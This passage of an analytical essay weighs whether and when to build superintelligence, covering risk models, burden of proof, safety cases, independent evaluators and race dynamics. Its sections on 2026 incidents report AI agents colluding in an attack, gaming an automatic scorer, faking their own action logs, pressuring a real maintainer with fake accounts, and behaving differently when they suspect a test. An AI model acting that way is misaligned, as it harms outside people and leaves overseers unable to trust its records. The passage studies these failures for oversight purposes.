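where *h* is the danger of having a model at the current level of capability, *k* is the danger of each further step, and *v* is the speed of advance. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and adding 0.69 to it halves the hazard. Both *h* and *k* can change as the AI becomes more capable. A slower company takes the same steps in the end but spends more months exposed to *h*, so in this model a steady slowdown reduces the danger only if the company learns enough in the extra time.

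Nobody knows how productive safety research is, so Gan works out how productive it would have to be. For the main scenario, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's example, in which AI goes from automating all software engineering to outperforming the top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so the company would have to halve the hazard almost six times. If it used all its computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and all of them together would take about 17 months. The company has 30 months, including the year of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no policy can keep both the hazard under the ceiling and the delay within a year.

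Gan proposes that the company first spend a year using all its computing power for safety research, then follow its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can do the capability research it originally planned with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The plan works if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years' service, because they get nothing for the first two and a half years.

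Pausing later could be better if stronger models make safety research more productive, or if lessons from early models do not carry over to later ones. But the company would meanwhile run risks that earlier research would have reduced, and it would then spend the pause with a more dangerous model.

In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the beginning cuts the risk to 15 percent, and no later pause cuts it more. That remains true if safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. If half the early knowledge is also lost by the end, pausing after about nine months is best, but it only lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27. Bostrom's advice to build quickly and pause late would therefore work best here only if both conditions held.

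### Whether a calculation should decide

Gan describes the scenario's numbers as judgements, not estimates. The 75 percent figure is high compared with the medians in surveys of AI researchers, which are between 5 and 10 percent. The model also includes danger only until AI outperforms the top experts, although a superintelligence might be most dangerous after that.

A more basic limitation is that Gan sets the ceiling at a level that uses up the year's lead over a rival, rather than basing it on how much risk people should accept. The model can therefore help a government avoid promises it cannot keep, but not decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. An 8 percent chance of catastrophe is still too high for anyone who puts *s* above 0.92.

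Aviation and nuclear regulators have much better data than AI developers do, but they still do not decide by calculation alone. The FAA considers a numerical analysis generally "insufficient" to show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, because the analysis is uncertain. It also tells designers to assume that any single part may fail, however unlikely that seems, and to make sure the failure would not be catastrophic. The US nuclear advisers hoped their goals would be yardsticks for engineers' judgement, and the NRC did not intend its safety goals to settle individual licensing decisions.

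Calculating whether an AI launch is a good bet is more useful for rejecting the launch than for approving it. If the launch looks like a bad bet even on the developer's own optimistic numbers, it should not go ahead. But a favorable result isn't enough to approve it, because the numbers may be wrong.

### Precaution and the burden of proof

The precautionary principle is meant for decisions where nobody has reliable estimates. A mild form, adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Under this form, developers can't put off such measures because nobody has yet proved superintelligence dangerous, but they don't have to stop building it. A stronger form requires anyone who wants to go ahead to show first that doing so is safe.

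The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every option, because doing nothing can be dangerous too. Supporters of the principle therefore need a reason to treat the risks of building AI differently from the risks of waiting. The best reason is that a catastrophe would be permanent, while people who wait can still build later. This reason is weaker for people who would die waiting for a cure, since the delay is irreversible for them.

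Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, uses the precautionary principle in a more unusual way. Horseshoe crabs have survived for about 450 million years without general intelligence, whereas humans have existed for about 300,000 years and already threaten themselves. Klotz argues that intelligence may therefore be dangerous to whoever has it, and that even a well-aligned AI would have the same problem. If so, a developer could not meet the burden of proof just by solving alignment. But Klotz measures success mainly by how long a species lasts, and few people would choose to live as a horseshoe crab just because the species has survived so long.

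Aircraft manufacturers must supply convincing evidence that their aircraft are safe. This is sensible because they know the design best and profit from selling it, and both reasons apply to AI developers. But developers also need to know how likely success must be, since "safe" could mean a 99 percent chance of success or a 99.9999 percent chance. In 2013, Yudkowsky thought that engineers who could honestly reach 90 percent could soon reach 99.99999 percent.

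The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is thin. Suppose a rule requires a 99 percent chance of success, and the evidence fits anything from 90 to 99.9 percent. The developer must wait if it has to prove safety, but can go ahead if its critics have to prove danger. When a mistaken delay would lose a few percent of the value at stake and a mistaken launch could lose all of it, the developer should have to prove safety. The case is less clear if delay would be nearly as bad as failure.

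### When the probability is very uncertain

There is even less evidence about superintelligence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99.99 percent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, calls any number a wild guess and thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Anthropic's Evan Hubinger puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10 percent. These views differ partly because some people mean extinction and others include the collapse of civilisation.

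Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in 2025 that his best estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome was between 0 and 10 percent. He added that even trained forecasters struggle to estimate probabilities below 10 percent. A developer whose estimate is that wide cannot tell whether it meets a one-in-a-million limit.

One way to handle this is to average the estimates. If a 0.1 percent risk and a 20 percent risk seem equally credible, the average is about 10 percent. It would still be about 10 percent if the lower estimate were one in a billion, so the possibility that the danger is tiny gives little reassurance. A single low estimate is also less reassuring if the calculation behind it could be wrong. Suppose a calculation gives a risk of one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations contains a serious error, and the true risk in those cases is 1 percent. The overall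 risk is then about one in 100,000, roughly three times Compton's reported limit.

Averaging can also hide a good reason to wait. Suppose *s* is 0.7, half the experts put the chance of success at 99 percent, and the other half put it at 61 percent. The average is 80 percent, so building now looks better than never building. But if two years of research would show which group is right, the developer could wait, then build only if the optimistic group is right. Before subtracting any losses from delay, that plan is worth 0.845, the average of 0.99 and 0.7, compared with 0.8 for building now. This reason for waiting applies only if research can settle the disagreement.

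A more cautious method is to plan for the worst case that nobody can rule out, as Gan does with the productivity of safety research. The decision then depends heavily on what counts as ruled out. If Yampolskiy's risk estimate of 99.99 percent is not ruled out, almost nobody would approve a launch.

Ziosi and colleagues consider ordinary cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to such uncertain and dangerous decisions. They describe an alternative called robust decision making, in which planners test each option against many plausible futures and several measures of success. Planners use it for climate change and disasters, but its suitability for frontier AI is largely untested. Applied to superintelligence, it would probably favour a short delay over an immediate launch, because little would be lost by waiting if the system turned out to be safe, and waiting could prevent a catastrophe if it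 did not. The argument for a second or third delay would be weaker if researchers had learned little from the earlier ones.

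## Whether anyone can tell that success is likely

A limit on risk is useful only if someone can tell whether a system meets it. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, William Saunders, who worked on alignment at OpenAI for three years before resigning, ranks the kinds of evidence a developer could offer. The best would be a mathematical proof, followed by a theory good enough to calculate the risk, as physicists had for nuclear reactions. Saunders thinks AI developers will probably have neither. Next comes a safety case that scientists broadly accept, backed by tests, and then extensive but unsuccessful attempts to bring out dangerous behaviour. The evidence is much weaker if a model behaved dangerously and its developers patched that one behaviour without understanding it. The weakest evidence is "vibes", meaning guesses by people who have used the system a little.

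### Safety cases and risk reports

Suppose a company wants to use a new model for programming and must show that the model cannot send a copy of its own weights to an outside computer. The weights take up 2,000 gigabytes. All traffic leaving the machines that store them passes through a device that lets out at most 20 gigabytes a day, so a full copy would take at least 100 days. Staff check the traffic every week. As evidence, the company supplies the device's records and a report from a red team that tried for a month to get around the device and failed.

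This invented safety case has a claim, an argument and evidence, so a critic can attack each part separately. The critic might ask whether the weights could be compressed, or whether the machines have another connection that everyone has forgotten. The case is fairly easy to check because it depends on what the model cannot do. Once a model can get past such barriers, the company has to argue that the model would not try.

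Anthropic already relies partly on arguments of this second kind. In February 2026 it judged the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 to be very low but not negligible. It argued that the model showed no sign of consistent harmful goals and was not good enough at deception to have hidden such goals from the tests. The second half of that argument will weaken as models become more capable, even if their goals are fine.

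*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which dealt with AI that speeds up AI research. The public version stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. Anthropic's threshold for AI research refers to a doubling, so a slightly overconfident sentence can hide that a company may have crossed its own threshold.

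### What developers and testers failed to expect

OpenAI's tests in July 2026 depended on each AI agent working alone in a sealed environment, an assumption much like the one about the traffic device. After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had accidentally been given impossible tasks and were trying to get a passing score anyway. They recognised that the attack was out of bounds and unethical, but took part because they thought it would help the group to cheat.

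Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected something much smaller, even though OpenAI had already announced the break-in when she started. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) lists five things she got wrong. She had assumed that a few agents escaped separately to steal the answers to their tasks. In fact, the agents could already work out the answers, and most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

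Her last surprise, which has the most serious consequences for safety cases, was that the agents were trying to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators examined contained faked entries. The fakes were small and fairly obvious, and the agents made them to deceive the scorer rather than people. But people use the same records to judge whether a model behaves well, and the investigators noticed the problem only on their second-to-last day.

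Cotra thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that was known about six months earlier to a full AI takeover. That is a personal judgement, and one reader replied that most ways for a takeover to happen would not be possible within the next six months. Her list of mistakes is stronger evidence because it compares what a specialist expected with what had already happened.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had a similar surprise that month. It gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access on and some safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used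 fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. The testers had not told the models to avoid manipulating people. Cyber Daily quotes them as saying it had not been clear that such instructions were necessary "when using models with alignment training".

Developers may also fail to notice incidents. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while gathering material for METR. These contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Until August, though,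 the company could have claimed in good faith, but incorrectly, that there had been only three such incidents.

### Why a model's own account is weak evidence

A developer could ask a model whether it would do something harmful. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the July incident in a simulation to test how far such answers can be trusted. They stopped the model just before it submitted the malicious code. They then edited its summary of the work so far to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise.

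After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when the researchers let it continue its task, it kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs. Most of the other models tested also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm.

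Reading a model's private reasoning helps, but less than one might hope. Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly bad reasons supported the conclusion that would let the model continue. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and note that Anthropic's monitoring would probably have missed a similar incident, because the model's excuses would have made its actions look acceptable.

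### From present models to their successors

The same researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also looked at why models held back.

| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
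| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of bounds or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but the scores mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it ran into obstacles or expected to, and a more capable successor may get past them. The rate rose with each newer OpenAI model, from 0 to 7 to 32 percent. Someone who had seen only GPT-5.5's score might have been wrongly confident about its successors.

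Anthropic's newer models improved from 60 percent for Mythos 5 to 1 percent or less. The cause may be better training, or it may be that the newer models behaved differently when they suspected a test. Suspicion of an alignment test appeared in only 2 percent of Mythos 5's runs, and much more often in the newer models' runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which matters more.

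The improvement was also smaller in harder conditions. When the researchers replayed the July incident from just before the attack, every model they compared except Opus 5.5 sometimes went ahead with the attack. In a simulation of another incident, Anthropic found that Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5, but still at "concerning rates".

A model's suspicions can also make it look worse than it is. In 89 percent of its runs, Astra's reasoning included the claim that its tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked more freely because it thought nothing was real, although the attacks still broke its instructions. In OpenAI's own simulation, described earlier, Astra never attacked an off-limits target and its predecessor often did, so the two sets of tests ranked the models in opposite orders. A developer that ran only one set could in good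 faith have concluded that either model was better behaved, depending on which set it ran.

Testing is still useful because it caught the problem in Mythos 5 and gives developers something to improve. Developers can test a model before deciding whether to release it, but when they decide whether to train the next one, they have only the results from earlier models. To infer that the next model will behave well, they must assume that whatever made the current one behave well will survive more training and greater ability. The rises from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra show that this assumption can fail within a single generation.

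### How far experts disagree

Where direct evidence is thin, people often turn to experts' estimates. In the largest survey, the 2023 one mentioned earlier, Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 AI researchers and got 2,778 replies. The median answer was a 5 percent chance that future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents, chosen at random, estimated the chance of the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one, so the answers partly reflect the wording of the questions.

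In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to predict rare events, had 169 people forecast various dangers, debate in teams and revise their forecasts over several months. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting political and economic events. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. In a later project, the institute paired 11 people worried about AI with 11 sceptics. After weeks of discussion, the median forecast was still about 20 percent for the worried group and 0.12 percent for the sceptics.

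Past accuracy does not settle whom to believe. In 2022, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups underestimated AI's progress, the superforecasters by more, but the institute found no clear link between how well people predicted near-term events and how much long-term danger they expected.

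Breaking the problem into parts explains some of the spread. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider four ways humanity might survive AI: the technology stops advancing, people ban it, developers align it, or people reliably detect and disable dangerous systems. Catastrophe requires all four to fail. If each has a 20 percent chance of failing when those before it have failed, the chance of catastrophe is 0.16 percent. If each has an 80 percent chance, it is 41 percent. A fourfold disagreement about each part therefore becomes a 256-fold disagreement about the whole. The philosopher Leonard Dung objected that the list might leave out other ways to survive, such as aligned AIs restraining misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method therefore gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high.

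None of these figures is the chance that a particular launch would fail, but they show how much the rule's effect depends on what "likely" means. If it means better than even, the median expert in all these groups would probably call success likely, and the rule would stop almost nobody. If it means at least 99 percent, superforecasters might approve a launch that AI specialists would reject, so a developer could get the answer it wants by choosing which experts to ask.

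### The most optimistic developer decides

Disagreement is more dangerous when any one of several developers can act alone. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse in 2016. Suppose several well-meaning groups each judge whether a risky step is safe, and any of them can take it. The step then happens as soon as the most optimistic group approves, even if all the others judge it unsafe. That group is also the most likely to have overestimated the step's safety.

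A dangerous system can get built even if no developer is reckless. If five developers are able to build it, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe, the chance that all five judge it correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent. The chance that at least one goes ahead is therefore about 41 percent. With ten developers, it would be about 65 percent.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest that people in this position should defer somewhat to the rest of the group. If the five developers in the example went ahead only when at least three approved, the chance of a mistaken launch would fall below 1 percent. If all five had to approve, the chance would fall to one in 100,000, but a single developer who wrongly judged a safe system dangerous could block it. If each developer also had a 10 percent chance of making that mistake, the group would block a safe system 41 percent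 of the time.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because frontier developers train their models in similar ways and use similar tests. Suppose a shared flaw in the tests has a 5 percent chance of causing all five developers to err, and separate mistakes bring each developer's total chance of error to 10 percent. The chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is then about 27.5 percent, compared with 41 percent if the errors were independent. If the errors always occurred together, it would be 10 percent.

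Shared errors also make agreement much less reassuring. If five judges share the same flaw, the chance that they all approve a dangerous system is at least 5 percent, compared with one in 100,000 if they err independently. The flaw could be as ordinary as using a kind of test that models recognise. If models from every company behave well for that reason, five good results are not much better than one. Five opinions help most when the judges use different methods.

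### Who should judge

Saunders would not leave the judgement to the company alone. His first principle is that a risky decision should have the broadest and most legitimate authority circumstances allow, and should at least involve people without money or power at stake. He distrusts even those who have worked hard to make a system safe, because he thinks they find it hard to consider that they may have failed. When OpenAI was drafting its first Preparedness Framework, he was disturbed that it did not rule out releasing models at the highest danger level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether he couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several colleagues argued for a promise not to release such models, and OpenAI adopted it. But the chief executive still made the main decision and could overrule the internal safety advisers.

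Embedded evaluators remove some of this conflict of interest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a team from METR would get access similar to an employee's. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may remove certain kinds of confidential information. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals are justified.

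METR had much more access for its autumn study of how fast Anthropic was advancing than for its review of the company's February risk report a few months earlier. For the review, it saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also mentions answers to more than two dozen questions. For the autumn study, METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment.

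The public still could not check the result. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. That is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. But without the evidence, readers have to trust how a few people interpreted it, and by METR's own account it could often plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

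OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators less time but withheld less from readers. The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises, received over a thousand unedited transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators reported no removals that mattered to their conclusions, apart from a few marked in the text. They did not examine OpenAI's plans for preventing another incident, so their report cannot show whether those plans are adequate.

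Neither arrangement gives an evaluator the power to stop a launch. A company that invites its own evaluators could also choose lenient ones, and would be more tempted to do so as the danger grows. METR once published *Clarifying METR's auditing role* to correct the impression that it had audited companies or provided meaningful oversight. It has far more access now, but a company can still go ahead despite its warning.

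A regulator could order a company to stop. It could also compare confidential evidence from all the developers, which would reduce the unilateralist's curse because one optimistic company could no longer decide alone. But it would need staff as skilled as the companies' own, and its mistakes would affect everyone at once. AISI has such specialists, but its July test still went wrong. Governments can act with little explanation, as when the United States gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down two models.

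The wider scientific community would bring the most varied methods and the fewest shared interests. Dai's doubt that a small, secretive team can check its own work is a reason to involve this community, and so is the Statement on Superintelligence. But most scientists cannot see the evidence that companies remove from published reports, and open debate is slow. As a compromise, companies could publish the structure of a safety case and let a larger, rotating group of cleared scientists read the confidential parts.

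Readers of Saunders's essay disagreed about how broad the authority should be. One worried that a very large audience would hold decision-makers to confused standards, and preferred a small group of trusted auditors whose own work is open to inspection. Another wanted to focus on informing the public rather than giving it authority. Saunders admitted becoming less optimistic about broad authority since writing the principle, but still thought developers should try to broaden it.

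His second principle, that nobody should impose significant risks on others without overwhelming evidence of net benefit, proved hard to quantify. He first suggested that benefits might need to be ten times the costs, to allow for mistakes in the calculation. A reader replied that this would cripple most honest and responsible developers. Saunders withdrew the figure and proposed something like a 95 percent chance that the decision does more good than harm, after allowing for the decision-maker's own bias. Another reader suggested asking instead how many people without a stake had studied the decision carefully, how varied they were, and whether they agreed, which an outsider can check far more easily than a company's claim to be 95 percent sure.

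## Whether one developer's restraint makes the outcome safer

A developer that judges its own odds of success correctly might still not know whether holding back would help, because that depends on what its rivals do next. The earlier comparison of building now, later or never assumed that nobody else would build, and adding one rival can reverse its conclusion.

### One careful developer and one rival

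Suppose success is worth 1, a catastrophe 0, and a future without superintelligence 0.9. A careful developer would have an 80 percent chance of success, and its less careful rival a 60 percent chance. If the careful developer builds, it finishes first, so building is worth 0.8. If it stops, the rival builds with probability *r*, so stopping is worth 0.6*r* + 0.9(1 − *r*), or 0.9 − 0.3*r*.

Building is therefore better only if *r* is more than one third. If two rivals each have an independent 20 percent chance of continuing, the chance that at least one continues is 36 percent, so the careful developer should build even though each rival would probably stop.

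This version is generous to the careful developer, because it always wins the race and nobody hurries. The table relaxes both assumptions.

| What happens if the careful developer builds | Value of building | Building is better only if *r* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| It always wins and nobody hurries | 0.80 | 33% |
| It always wins, but hurrying cuts its chance of success to 70% | 0.70 | 67% |
| The rival wins half the time, and nobody hurries | 0.70 | 67% |
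| The rival wins half the time, and hurrying cuts the rival's chance to 50% | 0.65 | 83% |
| The rival wins half the time, and both hurry | 0.60 | Never better |

A company can therefore be more careful than its rival and still make things worse by competing with it. Dai charges that MIRI's plan had this kind of effect by drawing others into the race.

Stopping can also change what the rival does. Suppose that, without this influence, the rival has a 50 percent chance of building. Stopping is then worth 0.75, so building is better. But if stopping would dissuade the rival in four out of ten cases where it would otherwise build, *r* falls to 30 percent and stopping is worth 0.81, which makes it the better choice. If the rival would otherwise be certain to build, stopping is better only if the chance of dissuading it is more than two thirds. Stopping could also make the rival more likely to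 build, by leaving it the customers and investors.

### Why competitors cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of why developers might hurry. Each of *n* teams has an ability, equally likely to be anything from 0 to *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest ability minus safety wins the race. It then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

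Suppose first that no team knows anyone's ability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount *ε* raises a team's chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. The cut also adds a risk of *ε* in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If that figure is above 1, the team chooses complete safety.

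The formulas give the following chances of disaster when *μ* is 2, meaning the range of ability is twice the most a team can gain by skipping safety.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams, more enmity and, less obviously, more information about teams' abilities all raise the danger here. When everyone's ability is public, the leading team goes just fast enough that the second team can't gain by taking more risk. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it takes a 70 percent risk of disaster. A team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to take so much risk. There are exceptions. For instance, adding teams makes a disaster less likely when ability matters much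 more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own ability.

In the first column, when one of five teams withdraws at full enmity, the risk falls from 60 to 50 percent. But no team in the model is more conscientious than the others, so the model can't be used to test the claim that a careful developer should stay. In the model, a developer's caution depends partly on how close its competitors are, so a company should not assume that it will remain as careful in a tight race as it is now.

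### When rivals can watch and respond

The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, but real companies can revise their decisions repeatedly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that continuously adjust their speed while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Whenever the more capable firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

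To illustrate with their formulas, suppose safety advances at half the top speed of development. Suppose also that, at top speed, a firm's own progress raises its profits by 20 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers them by 10 percent, and that the risk is the same whenever the leading firm's development is ahead of safety.

If that risk is below 5 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. Racing together makes both firms' profits grow by 10 percent a year instead of 5, which outweighs the risk. If the risk is above 10 percent, the firms will not both keep racing, because a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival does not. Between 5 and 10 percent, either pattern can last. Both firms would prefer the safe pace, but neither can bring it about by slowing down if the other will race regardless.

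These firms count a disaster only as lost profit, so they would tolerate a yearly risk that almost nobody else would accept. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that cared about the wider damage would find it easier to slow down.

In the newer model, secrecy also makes restraint harder, the opposite of what one might conclude from the 2013 model. If new models stay hidden for a time, a firm can cheat and build a lead before its rival reacts. In the illustration, if firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year, a 5.5 percent risk sustains a safe pace only if models become public within about a year. With a 7.5 percent risk, the delay can be about six years. The results differ because teams in the 2013 model can use information only to exploit one another, while firms in the newer model can also use it to match each other's restraint. The newer model is closer to the companies' situation,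 but its favorable result for openness depends on firms wanting to match each other.

### Whether states would choose to stop

Governments face a similar problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is a catastrophe, both states suffer a loss of *C*. The winner causes a catastrophe 15 percent of the time if it raced, and never if it paused.

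Suppose two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest, so *W* is 1. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues consider, a state that races while its rival pauses wins 82 percent of the time. Under their formulas, both states race if *C* is below about 1.6. If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each state prefers to match the other's choice, so the result depends on trust. Above 8.9, each pauses regardless of what the other does.

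The thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9 if *W* is 0.7, and to about 0.8 and 2.2 if *W* is 1 but the technological uncertainty doubles. If one state has a clear lead, and would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, it would pause, even alone, once *C* exceeded about 1.4. The other state would keep racing until *C* reached about 3.6. Between these values, the leader's restraint gives a less careful rival a chance to win.

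The model's main weakness is that it makes pausing too attractive. If both states pause, one of them still builds a superintelligence, with no delay and no risk. That is closer to a race in which both take perfect precautions than to a moratorium. If a joint pause were worth only half as much to each state, the first threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 3.6. Roussel and colleagues point out that the states choose only once, that each acts as a single decision-maker, and that neither can choose to continue with more safety work.

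They also argue that states increasingly see loss of control as costly, citing open letters, polls and new government safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but not of what a government would give up to avoid the danger. Competition might also make that concern matter less. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable, though this is also a prediction rather than a finding. Two of the moratorium paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition.

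### Whether commitments spread

The models do not establish how strongly real developers influence one another. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted safety policies similar to Anthropic's since 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists these companies, which include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. None of the 12 companies, including Anthropic, is Chinese, so the practice had not reached the Chinese rivals that American developers most often cite as a reason to continue.

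It is harder to say how much of this was Anthropic's doing. METR had introduced the idea before Anthropic used it, and governments asked for such policies at the Seoul summit. Copying a document is also easier than accepting a delay. Anthropic reports that some companies also adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own, which is better evidence because it concerns what companies did. Anthropic had also expected that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it admits that this mostly did not happen.

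OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the best example of a commitment that later mattered. It appeared three months after Anthropic's policy and required the slowdown on Astra in August 2026. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety. If Anthropic's example prompted OpenAI to write the framework, Anthropic's promise helped slow OpenAI's work nearly three years later. The framework's role in the slowdown is well documented, but the evidence that Anthropic prompted the framework is mainly the timing and Anthropic's own account.

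In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own promises, but the evidence so far does not support that. Google DeepMind updated its framework in April. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the company now tracks some risks earlier and sets a higher security standard against misuse. OpenAI paused in August even though Anthropic saw no need to.

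Two companies are a small sample, and companies had already begun to loosen their promises before February. Anthropic broadened its exception for rivals in October 2024, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had made similar provisions by April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's provision could cover even a model with critical risk. The idea may have spread from Anthropic, or each company may have responded to the same competition.

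### What the pauses of 2026 show

The training pauses are a more direct test because the companies lost time. OpenAI's second pause lasted 11 days and ended on October 1, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). Anthropic's delay began the following month, but each company gave its own reasons, so the timing does not show that OpenAI's pause led to Anthropic's.

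StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial". Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. A company can therefore accept a delay of this length without deciding whether its rivals will ever stop. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, quotes Amodei as still considering a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A rival that believes him will expect Anthropic to resume soon, and has little reason to stop in response.

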